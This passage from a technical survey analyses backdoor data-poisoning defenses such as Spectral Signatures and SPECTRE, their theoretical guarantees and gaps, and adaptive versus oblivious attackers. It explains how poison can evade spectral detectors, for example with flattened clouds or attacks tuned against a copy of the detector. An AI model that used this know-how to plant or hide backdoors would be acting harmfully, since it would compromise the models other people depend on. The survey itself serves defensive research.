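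Choosing the trigger at random can also break the symmetry between triggers and features. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who edits a model directly and a defender who must flag the triggering input when it arrives. An attacker who controls both the original model and the trigger can start with a model that has an odd exception and insert the backdoor by removing that exception. The original and altered models may then look equally suspicious. But if the attacker must fix the original model before the trigger is drawn at random, a defender with unlimited computing power can succeed, provided that the backdoor affects a small enough share of inputs. The result is not about data poisoning, but it shows that a single restriction on the attacker can allow a defense that would otherwise be impossible.

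Khaddaj and colleagues propose the restriction that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding one training example with the feature changes the model's output on other examples that have it. They argue that a stronger natural feature would make a better trigger, and a defense would then have no reason to single out the planted one.

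To estimate these effects, they trained 100,000 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 for each of eight attacks. They then removed the most suspicious images and retrained. Accuracy on images with the trigger, which had ranged from 11% to 76%, rose to between 83% and 85%. Accuracy on clean images fell by about two percentage points on average.

Khaddaj and colleagues' assumption failed at first in one of the eight attacks. The attacker had poisoned 5% of the training set, so a random half of the data already contained so many triggered images that one more made no difference. They fixed this by training on smaller subsets, but they had found the cause by examining images they knew were poisoned. A real defender would not know which images were poisoned, and an attacker aware of the method might try to evade it by adding more poison.

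### Hard instances and real attacks

These hardness theorems don't show that real poisoning attacks are undetectable. In the moment-matching constructions, the attacker chooses the exact distribution of the vectors that the defender analyses. Someone who poisons a neural network usually submits images or text, and training determines the representations that the defender analyses. Tran and colleagues found that training amplified a faint pixel into a strong signal, which a moment-matching attacker needs to avoid.

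The poison also has to plant a working backdoor. A flattened cloud of poison avoids detection through the covariance by staying about one standard deviation from the clean mean, but no theorem here shows that such a cloud can plant a reliable backdoor. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026), no data-poisoning attack comes with a formal guarantee that every efficient detector will fail. The paper's own guarantee covers an attacker who edits a model's weights.

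This does not guarantee success for the defender either, because an attacker needs to defeat only the detector in use and can experiment with a copy of it until the poison passes. Pichler and colleagues therefore recommend that designers of detectors assume the attacker will adapt to the finished detector.

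## Do spectral backdoor defenses inherit a worst-case guarantee?

A guarantee that covers every possible poison holds even against an attacker who can test poison on a copy of the detector. Two well-known backdoor defenses use methods from robust statistics, where such guarantees exist. Spectral Signatures (Tran et al., 2018) looks for outliers along the top eigenvector, and SPECTRE (Hayase et al., 2021) also uses a robust estimator of the mean and covariance. Neither defense has a worst-case guarantee, because the theorem for Spectral Signatures restricts the poison and the theorem for SPECTRE covers only one step of the method.

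### One eigenvector per label

Spectral Signatures takes each image's representation from a late layer of a network trained on the whole dataset, including any poison. Within each label, it scores the images by the squared projection of their representations on the top eigenvector v and deletes the 1.5εn highest-scoring ones, where εn is an upper limit on the number of poisoned images per label. The defender then retrains from scratch.

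Spectral Signatures uses the same scores as the filter, but it makes only one pass and does not check the spectrum of the remaining data. It also deletes images from labels that contain no poison. A defender who allows for 250 poisoned images in each of CIFAR-10's ten labels discards 3,750 images, about 7.5% of the training set.

### The separation lemma

Let D be the distribution of the clean representations for one label and W the distribution of the poisoned ones. Tran and colleagues call the two *ε-spectrally separable* if there is a suitable cutoff on the distance from the overall mean along v. Fewer than a share ε of the clean points may lie beyond the cutoff, and fewer than a share ε of the poisoned points may lie within it. Their lemma states that D and W are separable if neither has variance above σ² in any direction and

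‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

where Δ is the difference between the two means.

The first half of the proof shows that v points roughly from one group to the other. As in the proof of the filter's certificate, the gap between the means adds ε(1−ε)ΔΔᵀ to the covariance, so the variance along the top eigenvector is at least ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖². The scatter within the groups can supply at most σ² of it. The gap between the means has to supply the rest, which gives

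(v·Δ)² ≥ ‖Δ‖² − σ²/(ε(1−ε)).

When ‖Δ‖² is at least 6σ²/ε and ε is below one half, the right side is at least two thirds of ‖Δ‖².

The second half uses Chebyshev's inequality. If a distribution has variance at most σ², at most a fraction σ²/s² of it lies more than s from its mean. Setting s = σ/√ε makes this bound ε, so at least a fraction 1 − ε of each group lies within σ/√ε of the group's mean along v. If the groups' means are far enough apart, a cutoff between them therefore separates all but at most a fraction ε of each group.

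For 5% poison and σ = 1, the lemma requires a separation of √120 ≈ 10.95. The means are then at least 9.95 apart along v. All but 5% of the clean points lie within 4.97 of the overall mean, and all but 5% of the poisoned points lie at least 4.98 from it, so a cutoff just fits between the two distances. At higher poison fractions the two ranges overlap, and this argument needs a constant larger than 6. Tran and colleagues describe their choice of constants as somewhat arbitrary.

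The poison can have any shape within these limits, so the lemma is more general than a calculation for Gaussian clouds. But an attacker can violate either limit. The flattened cloud that leaves the covariance unchanged is too close, with its mean only about one standard deviation from the clean mean. Decoys placed far out on both sides of the clean mean have too much variance. The lemma also requires a much greater distance than the one at which poison becomes visible. In the running example, a Gaussian cloud produces a separate eigenvalue once δ exceeds about 2.58, but the lemma does not apply until δ reaches 10.95.

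Even where the lemma applies, the algorithm can leave much of the poison in place. Suppose 250 of 5,000 images are poisoned. Separability allows up to 237 clean images beyond the cutoff, and these could have the highest scores. Deleting the 375 highest-scoring images would then remove only 138 poisoned ones and leave 112. Hayase and colleagues planted a backdoor that worked 63% of the time with 125 poisoned images, so 112 could be enough for a backdoor to work.

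The lemma also concerns whole distributions. The finite-sample version replaces the 6 with a 10, which raises the required separation to 14.1, and it needs on the order of (d log n)/ε points. In 500 dimensions that is more than 100,000 points, ignoring constants.

### Removal on CIFAR-10

The algorithm did much better than the lemma guarantees. Tran and colleagues report 36 runs on CIFAR-10 with a residual network and either 250 or 500 poisoned images. The algorithm removed every poisoned image in 20 of the runs and left more than 14 in only two. The worst run used planes labelled as birds, and 57 of its 250 poisoned images remained. In that run, the backdoor worked on 74.2% of triggered images before the removal and 2.0% after retraining, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. Across all 36 runs, the retrained networks misclassified triggered images at most 1.5 percentage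 points more often than a clean network.

The poison was easy to see in the spectrum. Mislabelled planes raised the top singular value of the bird class by about a third. Cars labelled as cats had a stronger effect, raising the top one from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second singular value rose only from 892 to 1,031.

However, these two attacks do not satisfy the lemma's condition. The planes moved the mean of the bird class by 6.2. If 500 of the 5,500 images were planes, which best fits the singular values, the mean of the planes was about 68 units from the mean of the birds. The birds' top singular value of 1,194 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 17 in their most variable direction. The separation was therefore about 4 standard deviations for the planes and birds, and about 5.6 for the cars and cats, while the lemma requires 8.1 at this poison fraction. The algorithm still removed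 493 of the 500 planes and all 500 cars. Chebyshev's inequality allows for very heavy tails, and those of the real representations were apparently lighter.

Tran and colleagues also checked whether a more varied clean class would hide the poison. They merged cats and dogs into a single class, "pets", and added images of cars with a trigger, labelled as pets. The algorithm removed all the poison in each of eight runs. When they instead labelled poisoned pets as cars, at most 6 poisoned images remained.

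### SPECTRE step by step

Hayase and colleagues had less success with Spectral Signatures when they labelled trucks as deer. The table gives the share of triggered test images that the network assigned to the attacker's label. The three-pixel attack is their m-way attack with m = 3. The periodic attack uses a faint pattern of stripes as its trigger.

| Attack | Poisoned images | No defense | Spectral Signatures | SPECTRE |
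|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| Periodic | 250 | 96.1% | 96.8% | 0.1% |

In the third row, Spectral Signatures made matters worse. It deleted only clean images, which raised the share of poison in what remained.

SPECTRE first uses a scoring rule to identify which label the attacker has targeted. It then processes the representations of that label in five steps:

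1. *Projection.* Subtract the mean and project the data onto their top k singular vectors.
2. *Robust estimation.* Estimate the mean and covariance of the clean points in these k dimensions.
3. *Whitening.* Rescale the data with these estimates, so that the clean points have variance close to one in every direction.
4. *Scoring.* Give each whitened point h the score hᵀQh/Tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(Σ̃−I)/(‖Σ̃‖−1)), Σ̃ is the covariance of the whitened data and ‖Σ̃‖ is its top eigenvalue.
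5. *Removal.* Delete the 1.5εn highest-scoring images and retrain.

The parameter α controls how heavily the score weights directions with high variance. At α = 0 all directions count equally, and the score is proportional to the point's squared length. As α tends to infinity, only the top direction counts. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4, which gives the top direction about 55 times the weight of a direction with variance one.

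The theorem that Hayase and colleagues quote comes from robust statistics and covers only the second step. If the clean points are Gaussian, then with probability at least 9/10, whatever the poison is, the errors are of order ε√log(1/ε) for the estimated mean and ε log(1/ε) for the estimated covariance, after rescaling by the true covariance. The theorem requires about d²/ε² points, ignoring logarithmic factors. For their 4,096-dimensional representations and 5% poison, that is about 6.7 billion points, but they have only 5,000 clean images per label. They acknowledge that real datasets do not have enough points.

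The projection does not reduce the dimension k enough for the theorem to apply. With about 5,000 points and 5% poison, the theorem would require k to be at most 3, even with favourable constants. In one of the SPECTRE experiments, the defense found the poison only when k was at least 85. In another, it worked only when k was at most 55, because the clean data had heavy tails in the remaining directions, which distorted the estimate.

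The projection also violates the theorem's assumptions because it uses the singular vectors of the corrupted data. The poison therefore affects the subspace, and the projected clean points are no longer independent draws from a fixed Gaussian. Hayase and colleagues mention two more principled alternatives, which are to compute the subspace from one half of the data and project the other half onto it, or to estimate the subspace robustly. Neither improved their results.

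The defense chooses k by running the procedure for many values and keeping the one with the highest average score. Across the experiments, this removed 98.2% of the poison on average and never less than 87.1%. With k fixed at 100, the average was 86.8% and the minimum was 4.0%. The rule works well in these experiments, but the paper has no theorem about it.

There is also no theorem for the scoring and removal steps. Even if the estimator were perfect and the defender whitened the data with the exact clean covariance, poison one standard deviation from the clean mean would still look like clean data, and no distance-based scoring rule could pick it out. A guarantee for the removal step would require assuming that the poison is far from the clean mean, as in the lemma for Spectral Signatures.

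The robust estimator helps even on samples far too small for its theorem to apply. Hayase and colleagues reran the three-pixel attack with 125 poisoned images to compare versions of the method. The algorithm removed none of the poisoned images without whitening, 37 when it whitened with the ordinary covariance, and 123 when it whitened with the robust estimate.

SPECTRE also failed in a few cases against attacks that weren't designed to evade it. With 125 deer images labelled as cars under the three-pixel attack, it removed none of the poisoned images, and the backdoor still worked 35% of the time after retraining. With 500 plane images labelled as trucks, it removed 374, but the backdoor still worked 58% of the time. Hayase and colleagues suspect that in these cases the network merges the poisoned and clean images at an earlier layer than the one they analysed.

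### How a theorem about one part becomes a claim about the whole

Quoting a theorem that holds for arbitrary outliers does not show that a spectral backdoor defense works against every attacker. The guarantee can seem to carry over because papers on robust statistics and on backdoors both assume an adversary who corrupts a fraction ε of the data, and both delete points that lie far out along the top eigenvector of a covariance matrix. The table shows how much the theorems differ.

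| Method | Assumption about the poison | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | At most a fraction ε | The estimated mean is close to the clean mean |
| Spectral Signatures | Also bounded covariance and a distant mean | One cutoff separates most of the poison from most of the clean data |
| SPECTRE, estimation step | At most a fraction ε | The estimated mean and covariance are close to the clean ones |
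| SPECTRE, removal step | No theorem | No theorem |

The filter's guarantee can cover arbitrary poison because the filter is allowed to leave harmless outliers in the data. A backdoor defense uses the same scores to identify the poisoned images, and no method can do this for arbitrary poison.

Robust statistics also assumes that the attacker cannot alter the clean points that remain in the sample. In both backdoor defenses, however, the network that computes the representations was trained on the poisoned data, so the attacker has some influence over the representation of every clean image. The clean representations are therefore not a sample from a distribution fixed before the attack, and the theorem does not apply directly, however many images the defender has.

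The original papers do not claim a worst-case guarantee for the complete defense. Tran and colleagues offer their lemma as "some intuition", although they also write that detection needs the "stronger guarantees from robust statistics". Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, group Spectral Signatures with defenses that "assume nothing". They mean that these defenses do not need examples verified as clean or poisoned, but a reader who took the phrase literally would overlook the lemma's conditions.

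Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) are more careful in *RPP*, where they list Spectral Signatures among the empirical defenses, which "lack formal guarantees". They know of no earlier method with a certified way of identifying and removing poisoned training samples. Their own method adds random noise to an image and measures how much the network's predicted probabilities change, since a trigger tends to keep them stable. They prove that it detects a poisoned image if a stated condition holds, so this theorem also depends on how the poison behaves, and it requires a clean calibration set.

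### The record since then

A defense can be useful without a worst-case theorem, since many attackers will reuse a published attack without studying the detector. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, found that SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the poison in six existing attacks. It removed only 6.9% and 0% in two attacks they designed to make poisoned and clean data hard to separate.

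Results can also vary widely when the attacker does not try to evade the detector. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) used a white square in the corner of the image as the trigger. A detector's score is the probability that it ranks a random poisoned image above a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance. On CIFAR-10, Spectral Signatures scored 0.934 when 1% of the whole training set was poisoned, 0.811 at 5% and 0.545 at 10%.

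The first two figures are better than they look, because Tamang ranked each image only against others with the same label and then pooled the ranks. Even a perfect detector would have scored only about 0.96 and 0.85. At 10%, a perfect detector would have scored 0.78, but Spectral Signatures did fail there, even though the backdoor worked on 97.2% of triggered images. The attacker had added about 5,000 images to a label with 5,000 clean ones, so the overall mean was about halfway between the two groups, and images from both had similar scores however far apart the groups were. The lemma excludes this case by requiring ε to be below one half. A defender could still have noticed the attack by counting the images in each label, since the target label had more than twice as many as any other.

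Spectral Signatures has also become a common defense for models that work with computer code. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) trained models to summarise Python functions and poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the data with one of three types of trigger, which gave nine scenarios. They tried 28 settings of the defense, varying the number of eigenvectors, the share of data deleted and the model that supplies the representations. Another setting did better than the usual one in six of the nine scenarios. In one of these, the backdoor worked every time after the defense was run with the usual setting, but only 4.3% of the time with the best one. In another, the backdoor still worked 99% of the time even with the best setting.

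No setting was best in every scenario. Using ten or more eigenvectors worked much better at 1% poison, while fewer worked slightly better at the higher rates. Le and colleagues found the best settings by retraining the model and testing it with the attacker's trigger, which a real defender does not have. The share of poison removed was only weakly correlated with how well the defense stopped the attack (rank correlation 0.31). The share of clean examples in the remaining data correlated more strongly (0.76), but calculating it also requires knowing which examples are poisoned.

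In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses and found that researchers almost never test a defense against an attacker who knows about it. More than 73% of the defenses had been evaluated on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They also ran more than 3,000 experiments with 16 defenses and found that performance varied substantially with the dataset, the network and the attack. A high removal rate in one paper is therefore weak evidence that a defense will work on a different dataset, and usually no evidence that it will work against an attacker who knows about it.

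*SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) applies Spectral Signatures to federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without revealing their data. Each participant runs Spectral Signatures and a clustering test on its own images, then trains a small generator to imitate the suspicious ones. A central server combines the generators and uses their output to make the finished model unlearn the trigger. This reduced the attack's success rate to as little as 3.88% in experiments where up to 40% of the participants were malicious. The method assumes that malicious participants poison their data but otherwise follow the protocol, including the search for poison in their own data.

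## Does it matter whether the attacker has seen the clean data?

The attacker in Tran and colleagues' threat model sees all the training data, but a malicious participant in federated learning may see only a small share of it. For robust estimation, this difference hardly matters. Estimating a d-dimensional Gaussian mean to within α takes about d/α² points against either an oblivious or an adaptive attacker, if ε is somewhat smaller than α. Canonne and colleagues call it "conventional wisdom" in robust statistics that seeing the sample gives an attacker no extra power.

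Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* that seeing the clean data gives an attacker little advantage against statistical-query algorithms, which use the data only through estimated averages. Suppose the attacker wants to maximize the average of a function with values between −1 and 1. Replacing one of the n clean points changes the highest average they can reach by at most 2/n, so this maximum is nearly the same for almost every sample. With 5,000 points, an attacker who sees the sample has less than a 0.2% chance of beating the best oblivious attack by more than 0.05. As far as Blanc and colleagues knew, every algorithm with a proof of robustness to adversarial noise could be written as a statistical-query algorithm.

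### Testing whether a mean is zero

Canonne and colleagues found an exception in the standard problem of Gaussian mean testing. The n clean points come from N(μ, I) in d dimensions, and the statistician only has to decide whether μ is zero or has length at least α. The simplest test adds up all the points and computes the squared length of the sum. If μ is zero, the result is nd on average, with a standard deviation of n√(2d). A mean of length α adds α²n² to that average, which exceeds the standard deviation once n is larger than about √d/α².

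When d = 1,000,000 and α = 0.1, 100,000 clean points are enough for the test, ignoring constants, while estimating the mean to the same precision takes 100 million. With 100,000 points, the sample mean is typically off by about 3.2, which makes it useless as an estimate. The test still works because the length of the noise, spread over a million coordinates, is almost constant.

The squared length of the sum adds up the inner products of all pairs of points, rather than averaging over single points, so one bad point affects n pairs. An attacker who sees the 100,000 clean points can add one more with the ordinary length of 1,000, pointing in exactly the direction of the clean sum. This raises the squared length by about 630 million, whereas a true mean of length 0.1 raises it by 100 million. Pointing it the opposite way would hide a real mean. Discarding points of unusual length does not help,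 because the added point has the usual length. An attacker who could not see the sample would have to guess the direction, and in a million dimensions a guess is almost perpendicular to the clean sum.

The defender can catch this point by projecting each point onto the sum of the others. Clean points have a standard deviation of one along that direction, and the added point lies at 1,000. But an attacker who controls 1% of the data can add 1,000 points that each have a component of one unit along the clean sum. Together they have the same effect, and no single point looks unusual.

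### The optimal sample sizes

The table gives the number of points the best possible test needs for the same d and α, with 1% poison. It omits constants and logarithmic factors.

| Contamination | Order of the sample size | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | √d/α² | 100,000 |
| Oblivious | the largest of √d/α², dε³/α⁴ and min((dε)^{2/3}/α^{8/3}, dε/α²) | 215,000 |
| Adaptive | the larger of √d/α² and dε²/α⁴ | 1,000,000 |

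The omitted factors could easily outweigh a fivefold difference, so the example does not prove that seeing the data matters at this size. But in a billion dimensions, the same formulas give a ratio of about 46.

The figure for adaptive contamination reflects the attack with 1,000 leaning points. In general, such an attack changes the squared length by about 2εn√(nd), which is smaller than the signal α²n² only when n exceeds the order of dε²/α⁴. Shyam Narayanan, one of the paper's authors, had designed a test that works once n is that large. It searches for a subset of (1−ε)n points in which no small group has an unusually long sum or leans unusually far towards the rest, then applies the simple test to that subset. The subset it finds may not be the clean points, but any two subsets that pass these checks give nearly the same squared length, so it does not matter which one it finds.

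Canonne and colleagues derive the same sample size from *differential privacy*, which limits how much any one data point can affect an algorithm's output. If changing one point changes the probability that a test rejects by at most 1/(10εn), then changing εn points changes it by at most 0.1. This holds even if the attacker chooses the points after seeing the whole dataset. A private test is therefore robust to an adaptive attacker, and Narayanan had already found how much data private tests need.

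The adaptive attacker has an advantage even if they can only add points, not delete well-chosen clean ones. When n is too small, a sample with mean zero and a sample with a nonzero mean can often be paired so that they differ in at most εn points. An attacker who sees either sample adds the points that only the other one contains. Both cases produce the same combined dataset, so no test can determine which sample was the clean one.

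An oblivious attacker cannot align the poison with the random part of the clean sum, but they know μ and can choose points whose sum has a negative component along μ. This cancels the extra length that μ contributes. It also gives the poisoned points unusual projections on the overall sum, which raises the variance in that direction, and the statistician can test for this increase. Ignoring constants, the increase is about 0.002 at 215,000 points, the same size as the random error in a variance estimated from that many points.

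This test needs the clean points to stay independent of the poison. An ordinary filter destroys that independence because the poison influences which clean points the filter deletes. To avoid this, Canonne and colleagues split the data randomly in half, use one half to choose suspicious directions, and delete points only from the other half. They set the cutoff for deletion so high that they almost certainly delete no clean points.

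### Fast tests

Narayanan's test and the test for oblivious contamination both use an exponential-time search. Canonne and colleagues found a polynomial-time replacement for Narayanan's test. It computes the table of inner products between all pairs of points and removes points until the table's eigenvalues and row sums look typical. It needs no more data than the original, up to logarithmic factors.

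They found no fast test that does better against an oblivious attacker, and there probably isn't one. Their low-degree bound and Brennan and Bresler's planted-clique reduction both suggest that fast tests need about dε²/α⁴ points, even under Huber contamination. In the example, a fast test would then need about a million points whether or not the attacker has seen the clean data.

The gaps may be even larger for tests with unlimited computing time. Canonne and colleagues conjecture that Huber contamination is easier to handle than their oblivious model, in which the attacker can coordinate the poisoned points. If they are right, 100,000 points would be enough under Huber contamination in the example, as with clean data.

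### Subsampling

Canonne and colleagues' result doesn't settle whether seeing the data can ever help an attacker much more than this. Blanc and Valiant proved a limit on the advantage for every algorithm and many types of corruption, including added, deleted and replaced points. Suppose an algorithm solves some task with n points despite any oblivious attack. The defender collects a larger dataset of m points, and the adaptive attacker inspects and corrupts it. The defender then runs the algorithm on n points drawn at random from the corrupted dataset. If m is large enough, the adaptive attacker's best chance of causing a failure is almost the same as the oblivious attacker's.

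In the earlier game with a hundred coin flips, an attacker who sees the other flips always wins by making the number of heads even. Now suppose there are 10,000 flips, and only a random hundred of them count. The attacker sees all 10,000 and sets 100, but does not know which flips will count, so it wins only about half the time.

For the general proof, Blanc and Valiant have to match every adaptive attack with oblivious ones. They explain the difficulty with another example, in which the data are fair coin flips and the attacker may change half of them. An adaptive attacker turns every flip into whichever side came up more often, so a random subsample contains only heads or only tails, each with probability one half. No single oblivious attack produces this pattern, because in Blanc and Valiant's model an oblivious attacker's points are independent draws from one distribution. But an attacker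 who first tosses their own coin to decide whether to turn all the data to heads or all to tails produces the same result without seeing the sample. A random choice between two attacks cannot do better than the more effective of the two, so some fixed oblivious attack works at least as well as the adaptive one.

They show that after subsampling, every adaptive attack looks like a random choice among oblivious attacks. To find these, they fix the values of k randomly chosen points of the corrupted dataset. If k is large enough, these values account for most of the dependence among the remaining points, and a small random subsample of the rest is nearly independent. If k is also small compared with m, fixing the values hardly loosens the limit on how much the attacker may corrupt. Both conditions hold when k is of order n² ln K/τ² and m is of order k², so the defender needs

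m = O(n⁴(ln K)²/τ⁴)

points. Here τ is the largest difference in success probability that the defender will tolerate between the two attackers, and K is the number of values the attacker can give to a point. If the attacker can only delete points or flip a yes-or-no label, K is 2. If they can replace whole vectors, K is enormous. Storing each of d coordinates with b bits allows 2^{bd} values, so ln K is about 0.69bd.

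### The price of the conversion

The fourth power makes the bound useless as a guide to how much data to collect. For n = 5,000, the test that needs 215,000 points against an oblivious attacker would need more than 10²¹ once converted to handle an adaptive one, while Narayanan's test handles the adaptive attacker with about a million. The theorem is valuable because it shows that, on a finite domain of reasonable size, letting the attacker see the data can raise the required sample size only polynomially, not exponentially.

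Some polynomial loss is unavoidable. With suitable parameters, mean testing takes n points against an oblivious attacker who adds points, and about n^{4/3} against an adaptive one. Blanc and Valiant give a simpler example with a larger gap. The data are uniform on an unknown set of values, and the statistician wants to estimate the set's size. The usual method looks for repeats, which appear early for the same reason that two people in a group of 23 are likely to share a birthday. For a set of about a million values, this takes on the order of a thousand points.

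Suppose the attacker can delete half the data. An oblivious attacker can do this by removing half of the possible values, but the other half still produce repeats, so the estimate is off by only a constant factor. An adaptive attacker can find the repeats and delete them. The statistician then sees only distinct values, however large the set is, until the sample size is on the order of a million and there are too many repeats to delete.

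Because of the factor ln K, the guarantee does not cover points that can take infinitely many values. Blanc and Valiant show that subsampling needs more data as K grows, but their result does not rule out a better method. Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) proved in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* that no method can avoid the problem altogether, by constructing a task that is possible against an oblivious attacker and impossible against an adaptive one.

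In their task, the statistician must learn a distribution that produces three kinds of data. Most draws are a fixed value that carries no information. Some are random elements of a finite set that differs between distributions, and a much smaller share are labels that name this set. With clean data, a single label identifies the distribution exactly. An earlier theorem of Shai Ben-David and colleagues implies that the task also remains possible if an oblivious attacker adds points.

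An adaptive attacker can add false labels that fit the data. Suppose the true set is so large that the sample contains no element twice. The attacker picks a smaller set that contains every sampled element and adds labels that name it. If the smaller set is the true one, the attacker adds labels for a larger set instead. Either way, the statistician sees labels for two sets that both fit the data. More data does not help, because for every sample size there are sets large enough for the attack to work. An oblivious attacker would have to name the smaller set in advance, and the first sampled element outside it would show that the label is false.

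This does not contradict Blanc and Valiant's result, in which the sample size grows with the logarithm of the number of possible values. Lechner and colleagues call their own problem "somewhat contrived", and their construction depends on sets of unlimited size. Computers store images and representations with finite precision, so the construction has little bearing on ordinary training data.

### Keeping the training data secret

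Canonne and colleagues suggest that secrecy is a "potential (partial) defense" against poisoning. Blanc and Valiant conclude that private data are not much more robust than public data. The two views are compatible because Blanc and Valiant disregard polynomial factors, which matter to a defender who has 215,000 data points and cannot get a million.

In practice, though, hiding the clean data from the attacker probably helps little. The filter's guarantees already cover an attacker who has seen every point, so secrecy does not improve them. In mean testing, only a test that takes exponential time is known to benefit. Secrecy is more useful when an algorithm is sensitive to chance features of the sample. Blanc and colleagues cite work by Deng and others (2021) on a standard Lasso-based method for selecting relevant variables. That method often selects the wrong variables if the attacker sees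 the data before adding points, but succeeds if the attacker does not.

According to Blanc and colleagues' theorem for added points, subsampling would repair this method. It could also help a defender whose data are public, because the defender can still keep secret which examples the algorithm will use. The defender has to draw the random subsample after the attacker has acted, or at least keep it hidden until then. Blanc and Valiant recommend that practitioners try subsampling even when they are unsure which attacker they face. With realistic amounts of data, this precaution has no guarantee of working, and it discards data without lowering the expected fraction of poison.

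An attacker also doesn't always need to see the sample. Someone who collects similar photographs and runs a published detector on them can learn much of what an oblivious attacker knows. Neither the flattened cloud nor the split spike requires the attacker to see any clean points.

### Why the equivalence does not rescue a spiked-model theorem

Combining these results with random-matrix theory does not show that the spectral test works against an adaptive attacker, even if the defender runs it on a random subsample. Subsampling turns robustness to all oblivious attackers into robustness to adaptive ones, but the running example covers only one oblivious attack, in which the top eigenvalue reveals a Gaussian cloud at δ = 4 that the attacker fixed in advance.

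An algorithm that withstands one oblivious attack may still fail against others. Blanc and Valiant compare the best oblivious attack with the best adaptive attack, so a defender can use their theorem only after showing that the algorithm withstands every oblivious corruption. A spiked-model theorem covers only a particular cloud or family of clouds. The flattened cloud is also oblivious, and the spectral test misses it. The equivalence still holds for the spectral test, but it implies only that oblivious and adaptive attackers can both evade the test.

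Fixing the size and direction of the shift would not be enough either. In the running example, the attacker moves 5% of the points by 4 standard deviations along v. If they pick these points at random, the variance along v rises to 1.76. If they instead decide in advance to move every point more than 1.645 standard deviations below the mean along v, they still move 5% of the data, but most of these points land at a similar distance above the mean. The variance along v therefore falls to 0.93, although the mean still moves by 0.2. Blanc and Valiant's oblivious attacker can use this rule because it treats each point without reference to the others. The spiked model excludes it because its attacker picks points at random.

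One advantage of seeing the data is that the attacker can hide a larger shift along the direction in which the sample varies least. Subsampling removes this advantage. If the defender analyses a random 5,000 points from a much larger dataset, the subsample no longer varies unusually little along that direction, and the critical shift returns to nearly its usual value. But this helps only if the poison is still a Gaussian cloud.

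Blanc and Valiant's framework lets an analyst forbid some changes entirely, for example by allowing the attacker to change an image's label but not the image. The analyst cannot require the attacker to choose at random among the permitted changes or to draw the poison from a Gaussian distribution. Applying the equivalence to a spectral method would therefore require a proof that the method works for every distribution of the permitted poison, which would already be a worst-case guarantee.

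## Do sharp recovery thresholds hold when the data are tampered with?

The spectral test misses a flattened cloud because any spike would come from the poison, and an attacker can choose poison that doesn't produce one. In many other problems the spike is in the clean data, and the statistician tries to recover it while an attacker tries to hide it. Several of these problems have a sharp threshold on clean data, like the BBP threshold, and theorists have also studied them with an adversary added. Sometimes the threshold stays the same but the usual algorithm fails. In other cases the threshold moves, or the required sample size jumps.

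### Sparse principal components

Suppose the data come from N(0, I + θvvᵀ), where v is a unit vector with at most k nonzero coordinates out of d, and the task is to estimate v. Above the BBP threshold, if k is not too large, a fast method works that computes the top eigenvector of the sample covariance and keeps its k largest entries.

Sparsity can still help below the threshold. *Diagonal thresholding* selects the k coordinates with the largest sample variances and computes the top eigenvector using only those coordinates. If the nonzero entries of v have equal size, each relevant coordinate has variance 1 + θ/k and the others have variance 1. Telling the two groups apart takes about k² log d/θ² points. *Covariance thresholding* sets the small entries of the covariance matrix to zero before computing its top eigenvector, and in some cases needs slightly fewer points.

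d'Orsi, Kothari and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse PCA*, added an attacker who may change every number in the dataset slightly. When θ is at least 1, the limit on each change is a small constant times √(θ/k). The spike itself contributes about √(θ/k) to each number in the relevant coordinates, so much larger changes could erase it. With θ = 1 and k = 100, this is 0.1, in a dataset whose numbers have a standard deviation of about 1.

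Diagonal thresholding fails under much smaller changes. In this example the relevant coordinates have variance 1.01. If the attacker multiplies every number in the irrelevant coordinates by 1.01, their variance rises to 1.02, and the algorithm selects the wrong coordinates. The attacker defeats covariance thresholding by adding faint patterns to the irrelevant coordinates. These patterns produce larger eigenvalues than the spike does.

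An attacker can also defeat the top eigenvector above the BBP threshold, as long as θ is below about d/n. In the spiked model, each data point has a random score for how much of v it contains. The n scores together define a direction in n-dimensional space, and the spike makes the data vary more along it. The attacker shrinks the noise along this direction until the total variation looks normal, which changes each number in the data by only about 1/√n.

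Exhaustive search over all k-sparse directions withstands every permitted change. The reason is easiest to see in a symmetric version of the problem, where the statistician observes a d × d matrix Y = θvvᵀ + W + E, with W the noise and E the attacker's changes. Let x be the k-sparse unit vector that maximises xᵀYx. Since x does at least as well as v,

θ(x·v)² ≥ θ − 2 max|zᵀWz| − 2 max|zᵀEz|,

where both maxima run over k-sparse unit vectors z. The absolute values of the entries of z add up to at most √k, so |zᵀEz| is at most k times the largest entry of E. This bound holds for any pattern of changes.

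Exhaustive search takes exponential time, but d'Orsi and colleagues show that a *semidefinite program*, a convex optimisation problem solvable in polynomial time, gives the same protection. It searches a larger set that includes all the k-sparse directions, but the attacker's contribution there is still at most k times the largest entry of E. Unlike the thresholding algorithms, the program also provides a certificate that bounds the variance of the noise in every sparse direction.

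Below the BBP threshold, the semidefinite program withstands this tampering and needs almost no more spike strength than the thresholding methods. However, it has about d² variables and is much slower. The threshold for polynomial-time recovery therefore stays about the same under tampering, though with a different algorithm.

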